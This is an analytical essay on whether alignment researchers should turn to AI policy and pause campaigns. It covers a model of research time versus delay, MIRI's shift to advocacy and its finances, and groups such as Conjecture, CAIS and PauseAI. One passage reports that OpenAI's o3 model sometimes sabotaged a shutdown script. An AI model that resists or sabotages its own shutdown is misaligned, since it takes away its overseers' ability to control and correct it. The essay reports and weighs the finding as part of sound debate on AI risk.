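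She also argued that coordination needn't involve a world government or a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and this takes no agreement, because people know it would do them no good. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builder, good information about the danger might do much to prevent people from building it. Her essay seems to have had an effect. One reader who had hesitated over a draft recalled a large shift in strategy among people he knew around the time it came out.

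### What a year of delay is worth

A simple model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose alignment needs *S* more years of work, and that in *T* years somebody will build AI dangerous enough to need it. The chance that alignment arrives in time is then P(*S* ≤ *T*).

Research lowers *S*, and delay raises *T*. Lowering *S* by a year changes the chance of success to P(*S* − 1 ≤ *T*), which equals P(*S* ≤ *T* + 1), the chance after raising *T* by a year. The two changes therefore help equally however pessimistic someone is, so pessimism alone is not a reason to prefer policy work.

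A year's delay gives 300 researchers another year each, but the multiplier argument overlooks that taking a year off *S* also requires 300 researcher-years. An average researcher therefore takes about 1/300 of a year, or 29 hours, off *S* with each year of work. Someone who switches from research to delaying AI does better only if they delay it by more than 29 hours for each year they work.

In a comment on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), by Larsen and his co-authors, Linch doubted that most people could buy much time. Linch estimated that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI and about 300 were trying to align it. If one person can slow progress only as much as one of those 30,000 speeds it up, that person delays AI by about 18 minutes a year, and buying time would be a hundred times less efficient than research.

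Linch's arithmetic is a good objection to persuading AI researchers to quit one at a time. It is less good against legislation, because a law binds all 30,000 at once. Most attempts to pass one achieve nothing, and a rare success might change *T* by decades. Policy work is better described as a small increase, *q*, in the chance of a halt lasting *L* years. It beats saving a year of research when

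*q* × [P(*S* ≤ *T* + *L*) − P(*S* ≤ *T*)] > P(*S* ≤ *T* + 1) − P(*S* ≤ *T*).

Suppose that *T* is 5 years and that *S* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A pessimist thinks alignment needs about 20 years, with a standard deviation of 8 years, while an optimist thinks it needs about 6, with a standard deviation of 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
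|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with no change | 3% | 37% |
| Gain from saving one year of research | 1.0 points | 13 points |
| Gain from a 2-point higher chance of a 20-year halt | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Rise in the chance of a halt that would match a year saved | 1.4 points | 21 points |

The halt is worth nearly the same to the pessimist and the optimist, but they value research very differently. For the pessimist, alignment would still be very unlikely to succeed after one more year, while 20 more years would raise the chance of success from 3 to 73 percent. Each year of delay is worth more than the one before until *T* reaches 20. For the optimist, the most valuable years come near the start, and most of a 20-year halt is wasted.

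The comparison also works for one person, who can't save a year of research or raise the chance of a halt by two percentage points. If a pessimist's career in alignment research would shorten *S* by one day, a policy career is better when it raises the chance of a 20-year halt by more than about 1 in 30,000. For an optimist, the threshold is about 1 in 1,800. People also differ in their abilities, and a gifted interpretability researcher may be a poor lobbyist.

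The choice between policy and research depends heavily on the length of the halt. If the 2-point increase were in the chance of a 5-year halt, the pessimist would gain only 0.15 points and should stay in research. For a 2-point increase to make policy the better choice, the halt must last a little over 15 years. Pessimism is therefore a reason to seek a very long halt, but it gives little support to rules that would delay a model by a few months. Such rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, and an optimist would gain more from a few months than a pessimist would.

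Believing that alignment is running late is also not enough to make policy work the better choice. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues against racing China on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any cognitive task as well as a person, is nearer than any method of aligning or controlling it. The optimist in the illustration put the chance of success at only 37 percent and so would agree with Tegmark that alignment is behind. But the optimist would still get ten times as much from a year of research as from the attempt at a halt.

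The model leaves out some benefits of a halt. It counts a halt as useful only if researchers finish alignment before it ends, but 20 more years of life would be worth something even if they didn't. For someone who thinks alignment needs a century, a 20-year halt hardly changes the chance of success, and the remaining hope is an indefinite halt. The model also assumes that companies would use a solution. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* questions this, because safeguards take time and money from companies in a race. If companies might not use a solution, alignment research is less valuable. A delay is also less valuable, unless the government that imposes it makes companies use the results.

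### Whether a long halt is attainable

The argument then depends on whether a halt of 15 years or more is possible. Grace's examples show that long delays happen, such as the strep A ban, which lasted about three decades. But that was one country's restriction on a medical product, and no army or trillion-dollar industry had a stake in the result. A halt to frontier AI would have to hold across rival states, and any country that kept to it would give up more as the technology improved.

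The physical argument that a pause is attainable rests on the large number of chips training needs. Alek Westover, writing as a student in late 2024, estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 25,000 advanced chips running for 100 days. Such a project would be hard to hide, and a government willing to confiscate chips could stop it. But, as Yudkowsky argued, the same result takes fewer chips as algorithms improve, so a ban gets harder to enforce each year. Westover concedes this and adds that a pause that let chip production continue would do more harm than good, because companies would stockpile chips and make a sudden leap when it ended.

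Christiano expected much shorter delays. In a discussion with a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, he predicted three to six months of delay if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. For the pessimist in the illustration, even a guaranteed two-year delay would add only about 2 points. If Christiano is right about how long a delay politics can produce, pessimists have been moving into policy to seek delays too short to help much.

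Events in 2026 suggest that asking for at least some delay has become easier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people from all the major Western ones, had signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. In 2022, people in the field feared that such a request would turn AI researchers against them. The statement is good evidence that this fear was exaggerated, but much weaker evidence for a 20-year halt, which would require far more of governments than pacing would.

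None of this gives a figure for *q*. The pessimist's threshold of 1.4 points is so low that hardly any evidence could show a campaign falls below it, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument as well as grateful for it. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky warned against clever schemes that people adopt because everything else is hopeless, and he thought a plan that seems 40 percent likely to work in an untested field really has no chance. A campaign can also backfire. Larsen and his co-authors shared Alexander's worry about handing the lead to less careful companies. They guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead, but Larsen still considered this worry the strongest objection to their proposal.

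### Alignment research that speeds up AI

The case for leaving alignment work is stronger if that work also brings dangerous AI closer. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* makes this its first argument, claiming that much alignment research is also capabilities research. In the model, a project that takes *a* years off *S* and *b* years off *T* helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. Otherwise, even an optimist would consider the project harmful.

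People mostly argue about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers developed the method as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that RLHF had contributed little to the companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. More generally, he thought safety researchers could account for only a small part of progress in AI, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up.

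One commenter was baffled by this so soon after the release of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as a $10 billion investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Another reply was that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference to safety either, and if they wouldn't have, his work had sped them up.

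Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the assumption that advancing AI does little harm when others would soon have done the same. It argues that the harm is greater than it looks and that a merely plausible excuse for advancing AI is not good enough.

The $10 billion is a guess about the effect of a whole product, and it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the decision to offer the public a free chatbot. The dilemma is also less damaging than it sounds. If safety researchers had developed RLHF two years before anyone else would have, they would have shortened *T* by some part of those two years and given alignment researchers two more years to study the method's flaws. Which effect is larger is unknown. Still, the critics have a point about this case, since RLHF helped turn a research model into a product that started a race.

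MIRI took the worry seriously enough to stop publishing most of its research in 2018. One of its researchers later thought this had been overcautious, because MIRI had little evidence that its ideas would reach OpenAI and speed up work there. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) argues that this kind of withdrawal does more harm than good. Anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence will learn a good deal about building a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid every idea that might advance AI will avoid the best ideas about alignment too.

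The essay argues that when individuals withdraw from AI research, governments become less likely to impose a slowdown on everyone. Politicians listened to warnings about AI in 2023 partly because eminent AI researchers signed them. If everyone who was worried had left AI research years earlier, the experts who remained would have told governments there was nothing to fear. One critic in the comments wanted researchers to decide case by case. He argued that a discovery that anyone building advanced AI is bound to make can wait, because somebody else will eventually publish it and safety researchers can then discuss it freely.

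The claim is plausible for methods that make products better, but doubtful for alignment research as a whole. Even where it is true, it doesn't lead directly to policy work. A researcher who regrets working on RLHF could turn to dangerous-capability tests or pure theory, which are both still technical work.

### Research during a halt

For the pessimist, the value of a halt also depends on research continuing during it. Many alignment researchers think they need to study frontier models. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that expecting the world to solve alignment without AI experiments was like asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments. Nora Belrose made a related point in her case against a pause.

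Westover accepts the objection. He grants that a ban on computing power would stop empirical alignment researchers from working, so a pause would give them no extra time. He says the pause should instead provide a few years for intense political work on international regulation, which people can do without GPUs. His position is consistent, but he gives up the argument from *S* and *T*. The pause has to lead to a lasting political settlement, and if it doesn't, alignment will be no closer when development resumes.

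In the model, if research during a halt goes at half its normal speed, a 20-year halt is worth 10 years of research at full speed. Raising the chance of such a halt by 2 points then gives the pessimist about 0.5 points, half as much as saving a year of research. It gives more than saving a year only if research during the halt continues at more than about three-quarters of its normal speed.

If a ban covered only new and larger models, researchers could go on studying the existing ones without having to start again with each release. By 2026 those models were far more capable than anything available when Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin*. The critic who favoured case-by-case decisions also doubted that cutting-edge models matter much for alignment. But if the worst problems appear only in stronger models, studying older ones won't do much to reassure someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

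Larsen and colleagues proposed halting late instead. Just before dangerous AI arrives, the field would be at its largest and know the most, and AI assistants might make a year of delay 5 to 10 times as productive as a year in 2022. At five times the speed, a 4-year halt would produce 20 years of research. This is the most attractive version of the argument, because it needs a much shorter halt. But a government would have to stop the companies when they are most tempted to continue, and researchers would have to trust the AI assistants. *AGI Ruin* argues that they could not, because people cannot check the work of a system that understands the problem better than they do.

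Researchers outside the frontier AI companies may reach a different conclusion from the same facts. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* points out that independent researchers have less to contribute if only those companies have the models worth studying. Policy work then becomes more attractive to them, even if *S* does not change. They could also get a job at one of the companies.

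### Ngo's objection

During a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Ngo also wrote that some people had come to see technical progress on alignment as hopeless, which he considered unreasonable. He argued that people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. He suspected that effective altruists had made this mistake about malaria by promoting bed nets when they could have backed vaccines and gene drives (which spread engineered genes through a wild population).

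He too would have liked to slow AI development, but he worried about what pessimism does to a community. He thought that researchers who are fascinated by a problem tend to make discoveries, while activists who think it is close to unsolvable may end up opposing the most productive research available, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

One reply was that if fast science applies to AI capabilities too, and capabilities are the easier problem, it would bring disaster forward. Ngo answered that nobody knows which is easier. He said that only a few years before people achieved flight and nuclear energy, Lord Kelvin and Einstein would have called many other things easier. Another participant conceded that he couldn't be sure alignment was hard, but pointed out that plenty of people were confident advanced AI would come soon, while nobody seemed confident that alignment would. He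 added that solving alignment too late would be fatal, whereas solving it too early would do no harm.

That reply supports worrying about which of the two arrives first. It doesn't support the claim that alignment is hopeless, and the argument for leaving research depends on something close to that claim. Suppose the pessimist still expects alignment to take 20 years but becomes less certain, so that the spread of the estimate doubles from 8 years to 16. The chance of success rises from 3 to 17 percent. A year of research now adds 1.7 percentage points to that chance, while a 2-point higher chance of a long halt adds only 0.9. (The wider curve includes some impossible negative times, but research stays ahead when they are removed.) Research becomes the better choice once the spread passes about nine and a half years, so a pessimist has a strong reason to leave only if they are confident that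 alignment will take so long.

*T* is also very uncertain, which has the same effect. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. In a large survey published in 2024, AI researchers had put it at 50 percent by 2047. Someone who takes both forecasts seriously can't be very sure that alignment will come too late.

### What researchers thought in 2025 and 2026

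Expert opinion did not settle the question. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. A few months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger had called it a hard, unsolved problem. All of them agreed that the work was unfinished, but they disagreed about how long it would take. Leike has for years wanted AI systems to do much of it, which would make *S* shorter than any estimate based on human researchers.

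Later developments have weakened some earlier reasons for optimism. In *Success without dignity* (2023), a hopeful reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky was reassured that developers trained the best models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning. He considered training on the outcomes of long tasks more dangerous, and developers now use much more of it. In a comment on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, an optimist argued that language models understood what being shut down meant and still didn't resist it, contrary to the older theory. He asked whether the pessimists' arguments had any consequences that could be tested within five years. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down.

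That result refutes the unqualified claim that models don't resist shutdown. It doesn't show that o3 valued its own survival, because a model trained hard to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as just another obstacle. The optimist is still right on the larger point that models follow ordinary instructions far better than theorists expected in 2015. Yudkowsky would accept that point but deny that it matters, since he expects the fatal problems to appear in stronger systems. The two sides therefore have little evidence that both would consider relevant.

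People's jobs make their views on alignment harder to assess. Ngo added a note about his job at OpenAI only after a reader suggested it, and another participant remarked that people well placed to judge alignment research often earn more and have easier lives if they reach certain conclusions. Leike, who is optimistic, works at a company that builds frontier models, so he has better evidence than most outsiders but also a reason to hope that it is encouraging. MIRI's pessimists have committed their organisation to seeking a halt. Researchers who lose hope are also more likely to leave technical work, so repeated surveys of alignment researchers alone would make the field look more hopeful over time even if none of those who stayed had changed their minds.

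## Research organisations that turned to policy

MIRI is the best-documented case of an organisation changing fields. It worked on alignment for about twenty years and now tries to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its leaders gave up on their main research programme in 2020 but did not turn to policy until 2023, and the delay is evidence about why they turned.

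### MIRI's failed research programme

MIRI had changed course several times before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on the alignment problem. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and trust other agents.

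In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme, most of which it kept secret. It hoped to find a way of building AI whose reasoning people could follow. AI companies instead train their models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network until the network performs well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so nobody fully understands it.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's approach was to blame. He still had some hope for the theory, but he thought alignment researchers had a deadline and should replace any project moving too slowly to meet it. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others started new experiments.

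MIRI then listed three possible futures for itself. It might house a variety of research approaches, commit to a new approach after a period of exploration, or carry ideas from the failed programme into later plans. All three were alignment research rather than policy. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other researchers.

For the next two years, MIRI looked for a better plan and supported its remaining researchers on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer spent most of their time on alignment research, so they had more time to explain their views. Yudkowsky wrote his 2022 essays during this period. A colleague said at the time that both now had fewer valuable alternatives to this kind of writing.

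### The new strategy

In early 2023, Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview and published his call for a halt in *Time* magazine. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who later joined MIRI's communications staff. In October, Malo Bourgon, who had run the institute's operations, became chief executive. Soares, the main author of its agent foundations agenda, became president.

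In January 2024, Bourgon announced MIRI's new strategy, which was to pursue policy, communications and research, probably with research as the lowest priority. The policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

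MIRI's communications strategy, which followed in May, was blunter. Its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI said that nothing less would prevent disaster. It also observed that policymakers work mostly through compromise, which makes it hard to persuade them to accept an all-or-nothing demand. As an American charity, MIRI can do only limited lobbying, so it planned to inform officials and the public and to work with groups that were freer to campaign.

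One person at MIRI dissented in the announcement itself, accepting a short burst of policy work but arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. The dissenter wanted MIRI to produce technical work for regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, and thought public campaigning with philosophical arguments was unlikely to lead to substantial regulation within one to three years.

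Lisa Thiergart founded MIRI's technical governance team in February 2024. That April it consisted of her and one other researcher, Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. They began by examining AI companies' own safety policies and answering requests for comment from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST. In November 2025 the team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. It has also compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and judged a halt to be the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had reached the same conclusion before the team existed, so the comparison is better read as a detailed statement of MIRI's case than as an independent test of it.

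### What happened to the researchers

Most of MIRI's alignment researchers did not become policy researchers. The agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, left the institute at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had grown increasingly pessimistic that its kind of work would produce significant results in time (MIRI, 2024). The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or having it work independently and raise its own money while remaining legally part of MIRI, but decided on a complete separation.

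The researchers had not necessarily lost hope themselves. In *Leaving MIRI, seeking funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found a grant. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he intended to. His main question was when an AI that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. He treated this as a problem of trust, because the AI has to rely on a successor whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. In the meantime, he asked readers for monthly donations.

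A supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but after talking to the researchers he concluded that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. He helped set up a group called AFFINE for several of them. He reported in the discussion under *MIRI updates* that it received only small grants and that the researchers still mostly applied for money separately. Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, has had more success with funding. The Israeli nonprofit ALTER reports that she and her team are funded until about the end of 2027, partly by British government bodies and partly by Open Philanthropy.

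The separation puzzled some people who otherwise sympathised with MIRI. They asked why it would drop alignment researchers if the purpose of a halt was to give such researchers time to solve alignment. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more. The employee was glad that the agent foundations work existed, but said MIRI's leaders had too little hope in it to keep paying for it.

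Soares and Yudkowsky also had a less familiar reason, which was their belief that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. In their view, humanity should first find ways to enhance human minds, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Someone who holds this view wants a very long halt and doesn't much mind if today's alignment research shrinks during it. Most pause advocates do not hold it, and Bourgon noted that people at MIRI differed in how much hope they had in enhancement.

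The people who joined the governance team are a different story. The MIRI Technical Governance Team publishes the career histories of four past and present members, three of whom had done alignment research:

| | Earlier work | Move to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Barnett | Reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, then technical alignment at MIRI from December 2022 | Changed teams within MIRI |
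| Lisa Thiergart | Research at MATS on steering a model by altering its internal activity | Joined MIRI in 2023, founded the team in 2024, no longer leads it |
| Aaron Scher | Alignment research at MATS, then supervised projects on sycophancy and interpretability | Joined in July 2024 |
| David Abecassis | Video game design, then a MATS project on competition between the United States and China | Joined from MATS |

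Barnett, Thiergart and Scher switched from alignment research to policy, so they count as migrants in the strict sense, while Abecassis was new to the field. All four had taken part in the MATS programme. But the three who switched had done alignment research for only a few years, and they are too few to change the estimate for the whole field.

MIRI recruited its communications staff from more distant fields. Gretta Duleba, who managed the team at first, had led software engineers at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor. Stewart had taught mathematics and programming before joining AI Impacts.

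By spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people, including five leaders. Ten of the others worked on communications and four had the title of technical governance researcher. An older version of the page, *Our Team*, named five alignment researchers on staff, of whom only Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein were still listed in 2026. The turnover confirms that MIRI changed its mission mainly through departures and hiring, with a little retraining. It also suggests that McAleese's figure of five full-time equivalents for MIRI in 2025 is too low, since MIRI had about seven people in communications alone that December.

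### Budgets, reserves and donors

MIRI paid for its first years of policy work with money donors had given it while it was doing research. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Because it received more large gifts in 2021 and spent less on research, it did not need to raise money again for several years. Roko, a forum user, put its assets at about $20 million at the end of 2022, when it had 11 people on its payroll. The other figures below come from MIRI's own updates.

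| Year | Spending | Assets or reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | about $20 million |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | $10 million, before new donations |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | |

In dollars, the organisation is about as large in 2026, when it focuses on policy, as it was in 2020, when it focused on research. Its median budget for 2026 assigned $3.2 million to outreach, $2.6 million to operations and $2.3 million to research. The "research" line includes most of the governance work, so it greatly overstates spending on alignment research.

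MIRI's finances also suggest that it did not change its mission to attract grants, since an organisation doing that would have wanted to know first whether donors would support the new work. At the end of 2024, nearly a year after announcing the change, MIRI said it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would pay for communications and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the argument was simpler, but it admitted that poor fundraising would force it to scale back drastically. Without large reserves, it could not have spent a year hiring and training people for work that no donor had yet agreed to support.

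MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, had a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and a further $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two larger gifts early in 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's funder. Together with the $10 million MIRI had in reserve, these sums come to about $26 million, more than three years of spending at the 2026 rate. MIRI had already been working on policy for three years, so the gifts cannot have caused its change of mission, though they did reward it.

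### The book and the work of 2026

MIRI's largest project under the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares collected endorsements from people with widely differing views, including the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. As it had expected, MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

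MIRI reported in its fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien mention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress that January.

In 2026 the institute did more to comment on events and to help other people spread the message. According to *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, its writers had started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary about AI. StopWatch covers jobs, robots and privacy in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will also read its warnings about extinction. The staff also wrote a newspaper article urging the American government to lead a global halt, promoted a documentary in which two of them appear, and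 advertised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. The governance team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. In the autumn MIRI was publishing memos for officials, including one that collected signs that China was willing to negotiate.

Little of this resembles MIRI's work in 2020, though the institute still supports what it calls a small amount of in-house alignment research.

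### Why MIRI turned in 2023

In his announcement, Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive to warnings about extinction than it expected. Until recently, he said, MIRI had more hope in alignment research, despite its lack of progress, than in policy, because the obstacles to an international agreement seemed so great.

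MIRI turned to policy once it thought political action was more likely to work. Doubt about alignment cannot explain the timing, because by the end of 2020 MIRI had already abandoned its main research programme and thought poorly of everyone else's. It had money and two well-known leaders with time to spare, but it spent two more years looking for research plans. Yudkowsky became still gloomier in 2022 but didn't propose a campaign, because he expected politics to fail too.

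MIRI was unusual in having no research programme that its leaders still believed in, so it had little to lose by giving up most of its research when the reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's article gave it something it preferred to do. The political opening alone does not explain the decision, because every alignment group saw the same headlines in 2023 and most carried on with technical work.

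This account is slightly too simple, because the new models also made MIRI more pessimistic. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and made it seem likelier that companies could build world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. Both of his reasons became stronger within the same few months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much each contributed. The added pessimism probably mattered less, though, since Yudkowsky already had little hope.

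MIRI also learned that the public was receptive partly by testing it. Yudkowsky's interview and article came before most of the evidence that Bourgon cites, and the response to them became part of that evidence. A similar article in 2021 might have failed, since few readers had used a chatbot by then. But nobody at MIRI had tried publishing such an article, so some of the delay may reflect a mistaken belief about the public, of the kind that Grace criticised in 2022.

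MIRI's loss of confidence is also limited evidence about alignment research in general, because the programme that failed was MIRI's own attempt to avoid gradient descent, which hardly anyone else was pursuing. Its leaders had always doubted the more popular approaches, so their change of mission was not a response to any new failure in interpretability or in training models with human feedback.

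### Would MIRI have any influence?

One reader of the January 2024 announcement called the change a probable net negative, expecting MIRI to gain little political influence and succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. The reader added that those applauding the decision probably had no power to bring about a halt but might have helped solve alignment.

Bourgon had anticipated half of this, writing that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This answer works only for people who share his view of alignment research, and it doesn't address the harm MIRI might do by spreading that view.

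MIRI has fared better on the second point than the reader predicted. Technical research kept growing, so any discouragement MIRI caused was small compared with the attractions of the work. The evidence on influence is mixed. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in 2025, and Scher spoke to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. MIRI has clearly gained access to officials, which it mostly lacked in 2022. But no government has agreed to the halt it wants, and many reports of its influence come from MIRI itself, some in an appeal for donations.

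A technical institute that takes up advocacy also has to decide whom to argue with. In the discussion of *MIRI updates*, one participant complained that MIRI neglected its best-informed critics, and warned that AI companies could call those critics as witnesses if Congress considered a shutdown. Another thought MIRI should prioritise officials and national security staff, because they had not yet made up their minds and would ask different questions.

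The book had a version of this problem. In her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had formed his views in the 2000s while thinking about hand-coded systems, and had reached the same conclusions about modern AI, which works quite differently. A MIRI employee replied, in the comments on the MIRI fundraising appeal, that the argument had never depended on how companies build the system. The employee argued that any AI powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and that a system nobody designed in detail would be even harder. The reply is consistent, but such a general argument gives a sceptical official little to check against existing systems.

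### Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety

Other organisations took up policy without giving up research. Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 to work on alignment, including interpretability. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded ControlAI as a separate campaign group. On its *Superintelligent AI* page, ControlAI now calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The two organisations remained closely linked, and in 2024 Leahy, Miotti and three others published *The Compendium*, a long explanation of extinction risk for general readers.

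Conjecture continued its technical work after ControlAI began. It had proposed building AI systems that reason in steps people can follow, an aim somewhat like that of MIRI's failed programme. Leahy was as alarmed as MIRI's leaders, but a separate campaign group let him act on that alarm without dismissing his researchers. In a headcount, ControlAI appears as a new advocacy organisation, with no sign that it came out of an alignment company. Miotti's own move does not count as migration, however, because he went from one kind of policy work to another.

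The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combined technical research with policy work. In May 2023 it published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Its sister organisation for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored a Californian bill on AI safety in 2024. Over the same period its researchers published methods for reading and steering a model's internal representations, and helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Its newsletter also includes both policy and technical topics. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies and the difficulty of monitoring a new OpenAI model for misaligned behaviour.

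Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, turned to outreach in 2022 because he expected public interest. His reason is closer to the second half of Bourgon's explanation than to the first. The centre also had no failed programme to replace, so it could add policy staff while keeping its researchers.

### A technical organisation that stayed technical

Some researchers who think alignment is going badly have responded with more technical research, rather than turning to policy as MIRI did. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, and members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute had launched a nonprofit called Sequent. They said they did so because "alignment is not on track". Sequent will pursue several lines of research that its founders consider short of resources, to find techniques that would justify more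 confidence in the safety of a superintelligence.

Soares could have written the same diagnosis in 2020, but MIRI's leaders and Sequent's founders differ on the cause. MIRI's leaders believed that the field was mostly avoiding the hard part of the problem and that more money would not help. A plan to fund neglected research makes sense only if some of it could succeed in time, so Sequent's founders must think the shortfall is at least partly due to a lack of effort. Some of them left a government institute to do this work while much of the field was moving towards government.

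## Who joined the pause campaigns

Few of the people who founded or ran the pause campaigns had worked on alignment. They came from software, animal welfare research, lobbying and other protest movements. A few alignment researchers joined, and some of them continued their research while campaigning.

### What the campaigns ask for

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies refused, the institute wanted governments to step in. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI. No company paused. Signing the letter was not a sign of deep pessimism, since six months would have helped little if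 alignment needed another 20 years.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of fixed length, whereas the statement's conditions might never be met. The statement also left companies free to keep improving their models short of superintelligence, a threshold that nobody has defined. The idea of a ban has since reached legislatures, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain.

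PauseAI wants a global pause with no end date. Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, explained the demand in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. The pause would apply to frontier models, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not to safety research or general work on hardware and software. She would base it on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though she thinks AI would need closer monitoring. Proposals to enforce a pause usually involve limiting access to advanced chips, because nearly all of them come through one supply chain.

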